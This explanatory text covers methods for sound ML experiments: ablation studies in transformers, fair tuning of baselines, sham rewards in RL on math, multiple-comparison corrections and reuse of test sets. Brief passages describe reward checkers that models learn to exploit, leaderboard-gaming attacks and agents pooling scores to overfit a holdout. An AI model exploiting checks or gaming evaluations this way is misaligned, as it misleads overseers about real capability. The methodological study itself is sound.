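A neural network can be tested without one of its parts in two quite different ways. A developer can train a new network without the part, as the speedrun team did with the attention gate, or a researcher can switch the part off in a network that is already trained. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) notes that both are called ablation studies, although researchers usually do the first to justify a design choice and the second to learn how a network works inside.

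Removing a part before training can give very different results from removing it afterward. A network trained without the part learns to work without it, so retraining measures what the part adds to the training recipe. A network that loses the part after training has had no chance to adapt, and may fail badly even if another design would have done just as well. Retraining also makes the training run the unit of replication, so it needs several seeds. Meyes and colleagues removed parts from trained networks, then retrained the networks to see how far they could recover.

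Switching a component off means replacing its output, a list of numbers, with something else. Three common replacements are zeros (*zero ablation*), the component's average output over many inputs (*mean ablation*), and its output on another input picked at random (*resample ablation*). In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) argue that each can do damage through what they call *deletion*, the loss of information about the current input, and *spoofing*, the insertion of misleading information. For instance, if the replacement comes from a sentence about Alice and Bob, later layers may use those names. Those layers may also never have received an output of all zeros in training.

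To separate the two, Li and Janson replace the output with whichever constant keeps the network's predictions closest to the original ones. They call this *optimal ablation*. A constant contains no information about the input, so any extra damage from the usual methods must come from spoofing. They tested GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the next word should be "John". For the median component, most of the apparent importance was spoofing:

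| Method | Replacement | Effect of optimal ablation, as a share of this method's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | 11% |
| Mean | Average output | 33% |
| Resample | Output on another random input | 18% |

Optimal ablation may not remove spoofing completely, since every possible constant could mislead the later layers a little.

### Self-repair

Switching off a component can also make it look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compares two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter language model. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the final prediction. The *total effect* is how much the prediction changes when researchers ablate the layer and let every later layer react. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although the researchers had expected it to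 be at least as large because damage should spread. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more and partly made up for the loss.

Researchers call this *self-repair*, and it is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual *attention heads*, the units that make up an attention layer, across a million word fragments. The model partly compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers, but a small, noticeable effect remained.

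Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give an example that closely resembles the invented overlapping parts. In GPT-2 small, three heads help to supply the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, and eight others act as backups. The intact model favours the right name over the wrong one by a margin of 2.57. Removing the three main heads changes that margin by only 0.28, which suggests that they hardly matter. Removing them together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects add up to. (For the invented parts, the ratio is 5 points to 1 + 1, or 2.5.)

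Backup heads do little until the main heads are gone, so testing heads one at a time in the intact model is a poor way to find them. Gong and colleagues instead measured the effect of removing each candidate before and after removing the three main heads, and ranked the candidates by how much that effect grew. A true backup outranked another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, they repeated the procedure with 16 other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth. The figure fell to about 40%, no better than guessing, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the three main heads.

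Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many components credited with "self-repair" are counterweights that already push against the main component in the intact model, not backups that switch on when it fails. Removing the main component therefore also removes what they push against. To test this, they reduced the main component's signal in steps instead of deleting it, in four models that had to judge statements true or false. A counterweight's response should change linearly with the signal, while a backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a reliable slope, and lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at others fairly well. Those other strengths lay between the fitted ones, so a gentle curve might have fitted too.

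Both processes may occur. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads one by one from a small model, and the backup heads' response grew while the suppressing heads' opposition almost disappeared. Under either explanation, a small drop after an ablation is weak evidence that a component does little.

### Matched controls for attention heads

A large drop also needs checking. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on a task that involves copying a word from earlier in the text and found several ways to reach a wrong conclusion.

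Huang found a programming error in existing ablation code. An attention layer calculates each head's output separately and then mixes them. The code set part of the result to zero after the mixing, so it removed a bit of every head instead of one whole head. Nothing in the output would have revealed the mistake, but the code's estimates of head importance had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

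Another problem was that accuracy could miss the effects of an ablation. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying questions right, so it could become much less confident without giving a wrong answer. On an arithmetic task it got none right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. Huang therefore measured the log probability the model assigned to the right answer, which can change in both cases.

Huang then picked the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average. Interpreting this figure requires knowing the effect of removing an arbitrary head, so Huang also tested 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 more drawn from the same layers as the chosen five. Removing a head from these sets lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.03 and 0.05, respectively, and no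 random set matched the chosen one. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, another 2026 study, similarly compares removing selected heads with removing equally many random ones, but uses only five random draws for each number of heads.

The chosen heads clearly matter for copying, but copying may not be their specific function. Removing them also hurt arithmetic, and the extra harm to copying was not significantly greater than for random heads (p = 0.078). The evidence was weaker in a larger run that Huang had committed to in advance (p = 0.27). A smaller model from the same family did show an effect specific to copying. As with the Donkey Kong transistor, it takes less evidence to show that a task needs a component than to show that the component's function is to perform that task.

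### How well models plan ablations

AI agents now do a growing share of experimental work, including deciding what to ablate. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tests this skill with two tasks. The first uses 83 papers with 230 ablations. A model reads a paper up to the end of its method section and proposes five ablations, and the benchmark counts how many match those the researchers ran. The second uses 350 complete conference submissions. A model reads a submission and proposes two missing ablations, which the benchmark compares with those that reviewers asked for.

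In the revised version of the benchmark, which includes models from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 performed best. On average across both tasks, it found 45% of the expected ablations, and 33% of its proposals were correct. Newer models may well do better. Letting models work as agents, with several steps and access to the files, did not produce better results than using a single prompt.

Ten doctoral students also tried the first task, each on one paper. Their F1 score, which combines recall (the share of ablations found) and precision (the share of proposals that were correct), was 0.66, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. Most of the difference was in precision, where the students scored 1.8 times as high as the model. Ten papers are too few to measure the gap closely.

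Little of the shortfall comes from models losing marks for good ideas that the researchers never had. Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals from a separate set of papers and found that 58 matched a real ablation and only 7 of the other 47 were valuable additions. The automatic grading, a majority vote of three models, is a larger source of uncertainty because it agreed only moderately with human graders.

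The models were better at proposing removals than replacements, although 59% of the researchers' own ablations in the first task were replacements. The replacements they did suggest were often just different values for a numerical setting. AblationBench tests only the plan, so an agent that chose the right head to ablate could still make the programming error that Huang found and get a plausible number for the wrong experiment.

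## Fair comparison: tuning, compute, scale and sham controls

A researcher can remove the right part, with correct code and plenty of seeds, and still draw the wrong conclusion about its effect. The two versions may differ in how carefully they were tuned, or in details that nobody listed. The control may lack something besides the part being tested. An effect measured correctly in a small model may also not hold in the large one the researcher has in mind.

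### A baseline that nobody tuned

An *optimizer* is the rule for adjusting a model's weights based on its errors on each batch of training text. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and researchers have claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times for its rivals. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) retested AdamW and ten rivals after tuning each separately.

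Every optimizer has *hyperparameters*, settings that a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. Several of the earlier papers took AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues made that baseline nearly twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters by changing only the learning rate. An optimizer twice as fast as the old baseline might therefore be no better than tuned AdamW.

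Let v(A, h) and v(B, h) be the true performance of the candidate and the baseline with settings h. A fair comparison sets best against best:

max v(A, h) − max v(B, h).

A researcher who tunes only the candidate, and runs the baseline at inherited settings h₀, measures this difference plus

max v(B, h) − v(B, h₀),

which is the improvement the baseline would have gained from tuning. More seeds measure that sum more precisely but don't remove the extra term. Giving both optimizers identical settings doesn't remove it either. For a hyperparameter called weight decay, the best value was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer.

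Wen and colleagues tuned in three phases because tuning everything at every size would have taken too much compute. On small models, they varied one hyperparameter at a time over a grid, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated until nothing improved. They then retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with model size or amount of data. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, they predicted the best settings from a formula fitted to the earlier results. As a check, they ran a full search for AdamW at that size, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best the search found.

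No rival optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and the speedup shrank as models grew. Muon, which came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, was about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters, and its model averaged 66.98% on ten benchmarks, against 67.15% for AdamW. The earlier paper on the Soap optimizer had tuned its baseline independently, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 times was among the closest to what the retest found.

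These speedups are measured in training text, not time. Muon's steps can take up to 10% longer even in a good implementation, which could cancel a 1.1-fold saving. The ranking of optimizers also depends on the training conditions. In a concurrent benchmark by Semenov and colleagues, two other optimizers ranked above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to that benchmark's much smaller batches.

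### Details that came with the idea

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning method from 2017 that largely replaced an older one, trust region policy optimization (TRPO). Its best-known idea is *clipping*. Let ρ be an action's probability after an update divided by its probability before, and A the action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. PPO maximises the average of

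min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where clip holds ρ between the two limits and ε is typically 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, making it likelier still earns nothing, which is meant to keep each update small.

Researchers widely credited clipping with PPO's lead over TRPO. But the standard PPO program also contained at least nine other changes that the PPO paper mentioned barely or not at all, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, separated the two by building the missing versions, PPO without the extras and TRPO with them. They trained at least 80 agents per version on each of three simulated walking or hopping tasks. The average rewards were:

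| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without the extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| Standard PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

Standard PPO beat TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Without the extras, PPO trailed by 56 points on Walker2d and led by 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. Shapley values calculated from the table attribute 93 of the 501 points, 73 of the 470 and −68 of the 220 to the core algorithm, and the rest to the extras.

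Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of extras for TRPO but used the standard combination for PPO, so TRPO's large win on Humanoid may partly reflect the search. The versions of TRPO and PPO without extras don't have this tuning imbalance, and the gaps between them are small.

The same caution applies to their test of PPO without clipping, for which they also searched over the extras. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes that version as indistinguishable from full PPO. That is fair for Humanoid (831 without clipping, 806 with it) but not for Walker2d (2,867 without, 3,292 with), where the 95% intervals don't overlap. Clipping may therefore have helped on one task, though much less than people had thought. According to the same survey, later researchers catalogued 37 implementation details needed to reproduce PPO on Atari games.

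### Rewards from a coin toss

A *sham control* for an AI system keeps everything in a procedure except the part that is supposed to make it work. It serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial, where both groups have the same appointments, similar-looking pills and the same expectations.

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a language model answers a mathematics problem several times, and a program checks each final answer and rewards the correct ones. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely. Papers usually compare the trained model with the untrained one. But training also changes the model's habits and answer format, so the comparison can't show that rewarding *correct* answers caused any gain.

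Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, supplied the missing controls. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model that began with 49.4% on the 500 problems of MATH-500, and changed only the reward:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
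| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points compared with no training, but by only 7.7 compared with rewards assigned by coin toss. With sham rewards, the scores of Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or fell. Sham rewards also helped Qwen much less on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model. The weaker rewards changed its score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

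Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code, and those answers were right more often than the others. Sham training raised the share to over 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15 points without any training. Code doesn't explain the whole gain, though. When the researchers withheld rewards from answers containing Python, rewarding boxed answers no longer produced a gain, but rewarding wrong answers still raised the MATH-500 score.

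Rewards assigned by coin toss favour no answer on average, yet they can push a model in a consistent direction. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which this training method inherits from PPO. After a word's probability has risen by more than 20%, clipping cancels further rewards but not further penalties, so random feedback pushes the word back down. A word that already has a probability of 0.85 can't rise by 20%, so it avoids this downward push. Training on random rewards may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tended to do.

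### The dispute over contamination

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed instead that the test problems were in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, the rate was 0% for both models. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on newly generated long arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady improvement. This is good evidence that contamination contributed, but the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new, and they may offer less scope for a habit like writing code.

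Some of the gain also came from how the untrained model was tested. Wu and colleagues found that it scored much better without the official chat template, and that much of the apparent improvement only brought the trained model back to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on such training, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained model than official or standardised evaluations did. Better prompts and decoding settings could have matched some of the gains without further training.

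Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, replied that contamination can't explain everything. Random rewards also improved a Llama model trained on a stronger model's answers, but didn't improve a smaller, possibly contaminated Qwen model. They argue that random rewards help models that already answer most training questions correctly. Their Qwen result suggests that contamination isn't enough for random rewards to help. It may still be necessary, because the improved Llama's base model and its teacher both showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

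Chen and colleagues also dispute the role of clipping. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of words, and Qwen often improved more without it. Shao and colleagues had found no reliable gain without clipping, but their unclipped runs varied widely by seed, so the few runs from each group are not enough to determine clipping's role.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in the sham control were correct, often because the answer key listed only one of several valid answers. When they removed these and trained Qwen on the rest, it scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct answers, and about the same as when rewarded only for format. This undermines the wrong-answer result but not the coin-toss result, because the coin toss used no answers.

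Part of the confusion comes from treating all bad rewards alike. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to exploit may ruin it. In one experiment, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing "python" reduced accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%.

The causes remain disputed, but whatever they are, a gain over an untrained Qwen model on MATH-500 is poor evidence for any new training signal. In a revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues describe the gains from random rewards as not reflecting "genuine capability improvements".

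### Gains that grow with compute

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the source of that gain by ablation. They define the *compute-equivalent gain* f(C) of a new algorithm so that it needs C / f(C) of compute to match what the old one achieves with C.

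On small models, most individual changes gave less than a twofold gain. All the tested changes together, including the move from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, well below the 21.7-fold gain obtained by multiplying the separate gains. Generous allowances for untested changes, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

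Their answer is that some gains depend on scale. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls with compute as a C^(−α) for the old algorithm and b C^(−β) for the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = k C^(1 − α/β),

where k is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale, and a small ablation measures it correctly. If β is larger, the gain grows without limit. With α/β = 0.8, for example, a change that makes no difference in a small experiment gives a 16-fold gain at a million times the compute. A change that does slight harm in the small experiment could also come out far ahead.

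Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. By contrast, reversing the main improvements to Transformers since 2017 hardly changed the scaling exponent. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the total efficiency gain was 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, both scale-dependent changes, accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

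The extrapolation extends far beyond the models tested and is sensitive to the LSTM's exponent. Unequal tuning is also a concern here. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both designs, but researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and a similar effort might improve the LSTM's exponent. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% either way, so that finding is more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

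The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but the gain is a constant factor of two when they are compared with ordinary Transformers. The implication for forecasts, according to an appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), is that even if automated research produced much better algorithms, their full benefit might not come until there is enough compute to use them.

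Small experiments can also make a method look better than it would be at scale. Muon's advantage shrank as model size increased, so testing it only at 130 million parameters would have overstated its value for a large model.

### What a fair comparison needs

These cases justify four rules. The first is to give the candidate and the baseline an equal *tuning budget*, meaning the same number of trial runs and the same search method, and to report both. Equal budgets are only roughly fair, because a method with eight hyperparameters needs more trials than one with two, and other people have already spent years tuning a popular baseline.

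Each version should also get the same total compute. If a planning step doubles the tokens an agent spends on a task, the baseline should get twice as many tokens too, perhaps for a second attempt. Self-improving systems need a similar control. Which version does better can depend on whether tokens, time or money are matched, so the developer should match whichever is scarce.

The next control is a sham version of the change, such as a search tool that returns unrelated documents, or irrelevant text of the same length in place of a new prompt. Shao and colleagues found that even placeholder text could substantially raise the untrained Qwen model's score. The sham also needs checking. Zhu and Kang first noticed the impure labels when they read 20 of them and found that eight were correct. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends sham rewards as a routine diagnostic, along with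 tests on several model families.

Finally, the developer should measure the effect at two scales or more. If the gain is f₁ at compute C₁ and f₂ at C₂, the trend is

ln(f₂ / f₁) / ln(C₂ / C₁).

Zero means the gain is constant, and a negative value means it shrinks. Two points can't show whether the trend is curved, and when the scales are close together, noise between runs can easily reverse the sign.

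### When full retuning is unaffordable

Wen and colleagues tuned eight hyperparameters for AdamW. Trying every combination of four values for each would take 65,536 training runs, which few developers could afford even on small models.

Partial tuning takes far less compute and removes much of the bias. Changing one hyperparameter at a time takes 25 runs for a first pass, though it can miss settings that work well only in combination. Sweeping only the learning rate takes perhaps five runs, and in the GPT-3 recipe it would have exposed a twofold error. A developer can also tune on small models and extrapolate the settings to a larger one, as Wen and colleagues did, with one check at the larger size.

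If there is only enough money to tune one version, it should be the baseline. A candidate that beats a well-tuned baseline at its own default settings is probably better. If it loses, the result is inconclusive, because tuning might have made it win.

Grouping also reduces the number of runs. Engstrom and colleagues could feasibly test every combination of only four of PPO's nine extras. Treating all the extras as one bundle let them compare the core algorithms with just four versions. The results don't show which extra mattered most, but they do show that clipping had received too much credit.

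A sham run needs no new tuning if it reuses the candidate's settings, and it may not have to run to the end. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the sham rewards produced large gains within 50 of the 300 training steps. Testing at a second scale adds little compute if that scale is smaller than the first. These shortcuts don't replace a test at full size, so a developer who can't run one should limit the claim to the sizes and settings tested.

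Someone choosing between two finished systems can skip most of these controls. If the candidate beats the baseline on the tasks that matter, at an acceptable price, it is the better one to deploy, even if its entire advantage comes from a better-tuned learning rate. The controls become necessary when the developer wants to attribute the improvement to the new idea, reuse the idea in another system or devote more compute to it.

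## Choosing among many candidates and reusing one test set

A developer who tunes both a baseline and a candidate may score dozens of versions on one evaluation set. This can mislead in three ways. *Repeated testing* makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. *Selection of the best* inflates the winner's score. *Adaptive reuse* means testing new candidates on the same questions whose earlier results helped shape those candidates, which can then fit the quirks of those questions. The first two problems remain even if every candidate gets fresh questions.

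### Twenty useless changes

Suppose a developer tries twenty prompt edits on the 500-question set and none has any effect. If the twenty comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Candidates that share a baseline run and a set of questions tend to have positively correlated results, which lowers that chance somewhat. With a standard error of 1.34 points, the best of the twenty will look about 2.5 points better than the baseline on average, because the largest of twenty draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean.

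| Useless candidates tried | Chance of at least one significant gain | Expected apparent gain of the best (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 64% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 99% | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 4.3 |

This inflation of the best score is called the *winner's curse*, and it also affects candidates that really differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for it. Let τ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains, σ = √(τ² + SE²) that of their measured gains, and κ the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (1.87 for K = 20). On fresh questions, the winner's measured gain overstates its true gain by

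(1 − τ²/σ²) σκ.

If the true gains have a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score among twenty candidates is 3.1 points above the average score. Picking that candidate is sensible, but the developer should expect it to be only 1.1 points better than the average candidate.

Adopting only candidates that score above the baseline makes the bias worse when most proposals are harmful. A candidate that is truly 1.34 points worse than the baseline will score above it 16% of the time, and in those cases its score is too high by 2.0 points on average.

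The same thing happens on public leaderboards. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that scores near the top tend to be too high and those near the bottom too low, and that keeping the benchmark private doesn't help, because the bias comes from sampling noise. Rescoring the winner on fresh questions removes the bias.

### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in a group of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below α by requiring each of m tests to reach p ≤ α/m. The chance of any false positive can't exceed the sum of each test's chance of one, so the correction works however the tests are correlated.

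The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of significant results that are false positives, with the share counted as zero if no results are significant. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure to control it. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most kα/m, and counts every result up to that rank as significant. It is guaranteed to keep the false discovery rate at or below α for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

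Take eight candidates with α = 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.00625 | 0.01875 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.00625 | 0.03125 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.00625 | 0.03750 |
| 7 | 0.470 | 0.00625 | 0.04375 |
| 8 | 0.810 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 |

Five candidates are significant without a correction, two with Bonferroni, and four with Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg includes the candidate with the third-smallest p-value, even though that p-value is above its own limit, because the fourth-smallest is below its limit.

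Bonferroni is the right standard when a single false positive would do serious harm, such as when the winner will replace a system that customers rely on. Benjamini–Hochberg suits screening, where a developer wants a shortlist for further tests and a few false positives only waste some compute. In either case, m has to include the candidates that the developer tried and discarded. The candidate with 30 wins against 15 had a p-value of 0.018, which is significant for a single planned test. As the best of twenty candidates, it would need a p-value of 0.0025 under Bonferroni, or 33 wins against 12. Neither correction removes the winner's curse, which inflates the measured gain of the selected candidate.

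### Stopping at the first significant result

Repeated testing can also raise the false-alarm rate when there is only one candidate. Suppose a developer runs 100 questions at a time, tests all the results so far after each batch, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05. The p-value moves up and down as results arrive, so each test is another chance for it to fall below 0.05 by luck. If the change does nothing, five tests raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%, and twenty raise it to about 25%. With no limit on the number of questions, a useless change will eventually reach significance. Adding seeds one at a time until a training result becomes significant has the same effect.

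The simplest remedy is to fix the number of questions in advance. A developer who wants to be able to stop early can divide α among a planned number of looks at the results, or use e-values, which measure evidence and remain valid whenever the developer stops.

### Why adaptive reuse defeats these corrections

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competition leaderboards that shows how much damage adaptive reuse can do. The competition scores each submission against hidden yes-or-no answers and reports the score. The attacker submits many lists of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and builds a final list by majority vote among them. Each kept list matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages into a higher score.

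With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random lists, the final list should score about 61%, although its true accuracy on new questions is 50%. The best single random list would score only about 52.6%. The final list would pass even with a Bonferroni correction for all 1,001 submissions, because the corrected threshold is 3.9 standard errors above chance and 61% is 14 standard errors above.

The correction fails because it assumes that every candidate was fixed without regard to the test answers, but the attacker used information about those answers to build the final list. A valid correction would have to cover every list the attacker might have submitted after every possible series of scores. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rates for k candidates and n test examples. The largest error grows roughly like √(log k / n) when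 the candidates are fixed in advance, but a simple adaptive strategy can push it up to about √(k / n).

### The reusable holdout

A *holdout set* consists of examples that a developer keeps out of training to check the result. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the developer and the holdout set. For each candidate:

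1. Thresholdout calculates the average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the training score. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

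The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold. The noise keeps the answers from depending much on any single holdout example, which makes it hard to fit a candidate to those examples.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the ordinary holdout set was over 63%, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. With Thresholdout, the analyst did not overfit to the holdout set. In a second experiment, 20 attributes did predict the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

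In theory, the number of candidates that Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them overfit. However, the proven guarantee requires about 1.4 million holdout examples to check 100 candidates to within 10 points with 95% confidence and an overfitting budget of one. The experiment used looser settings than the proof allows, so the guarantee does not cover its result, but its success is evidence that the method works in practice on that problem.

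### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, is simpler. It gives participants a new score only if a submission beats their previous best by a set step, and it rounds that score to a multiple of the step. Otherwise, it returns their previous best score. Most random lists therefore reveal almost nothing, and a step of 1 point allows at most about a hundred improvements. The worst-case error is on the order of (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), so it depends on the number of submissions, k, only through a logarithm.

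A second version sets the step automatically, at one standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the best so far. Blum and Hardt ran a stronger form of their attack against it with 4,000 labels, and the bias was no larger than chance would produce among that many random lists. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, the machine-learning competition site, and the Ladder's ranking was very close to the original.

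A step of one standard error is a lenient test, since a useless candidate passes it about 16% of the time. The Ladder therefore keeps a leaderboard's scores roughly accurate but doesn't show that each improvement is real. It also assumes that participants don't share information. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. A team of agents that pool their scores would have the same advantage unless they all had to beat one shared best score.

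Both methods limit how much information about the test set reaches the developer. If all the feedback fits into b bits, it can lead to at most 2ᵇ different candidates, and an ordinary correction for multiple comparisons can cover that many. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies this argument to a version of the Ladder that reveals only whether a submission improved on the best. With 50 submissions, about 14 million different feedback histories could lead to the seventh improvement. On 5,000 examples, the margin of error is 2.4 points for the first submission, and correcting for all 14 million histories only roughly doubles it, to 4.7. On 500 questions, the same formula gives about 15 points, which is too wide to detect a three-point gain.

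### ImageNet and Kaggle

Researchers had already been reusing some test sets for years when this theory appeared. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) checked whether this reuse had inflated reported accuracy by building new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, as close as possible to the originals. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

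The models' ranking hardly changed on the new images, and the better models lost slightly less accuracy. If overfitting to the old images had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had benefited from the most tuning on those images. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an early network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and could almost recover the original scores by choosing only the easiest images. The comparison can't rule out overfitting that affected all the models equally, but it is strong evidence that progress on the benchmark was real.

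*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) avoided the problem of harder images by using 120 Kaggle competitions, one of which had 35,000 submissions. Kaggle divides each test set in two, shows participants their scores on the public part, and decides the winner on the private part. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was within 2 points, and it was negative about as often as positive. Even among the top tenth of submissions, overfitting usually accounted for less than 1 point.

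The five exceptions had small test sets or a flawed split. One had a public set of 90 examples, and another drew all its data from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, far more than most sets of agent tasks contain.

### Why there was so little overfitting

Mania and colleagues propose that similarity between models limits the overfitting caused by reusing a test set. Among 66 ImageNet models, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been unrelated. When candidates succeed and fail on the same images, testing a thousand of them gives far fewer than a thousand independent chances for one to score well by luck.

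Other researchers have pointed to the number of classes, because a score gives little information about the right label when there are a thousand possibilities. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether they have beaten their previous best are in effect using the Ladder. Bertran and colleagues argue that successful recipes are short. A researcher may see hundreds of scores, but the final recipe is a few familiar choices of design and settings, which leave little room to fit the quirks of a test set.

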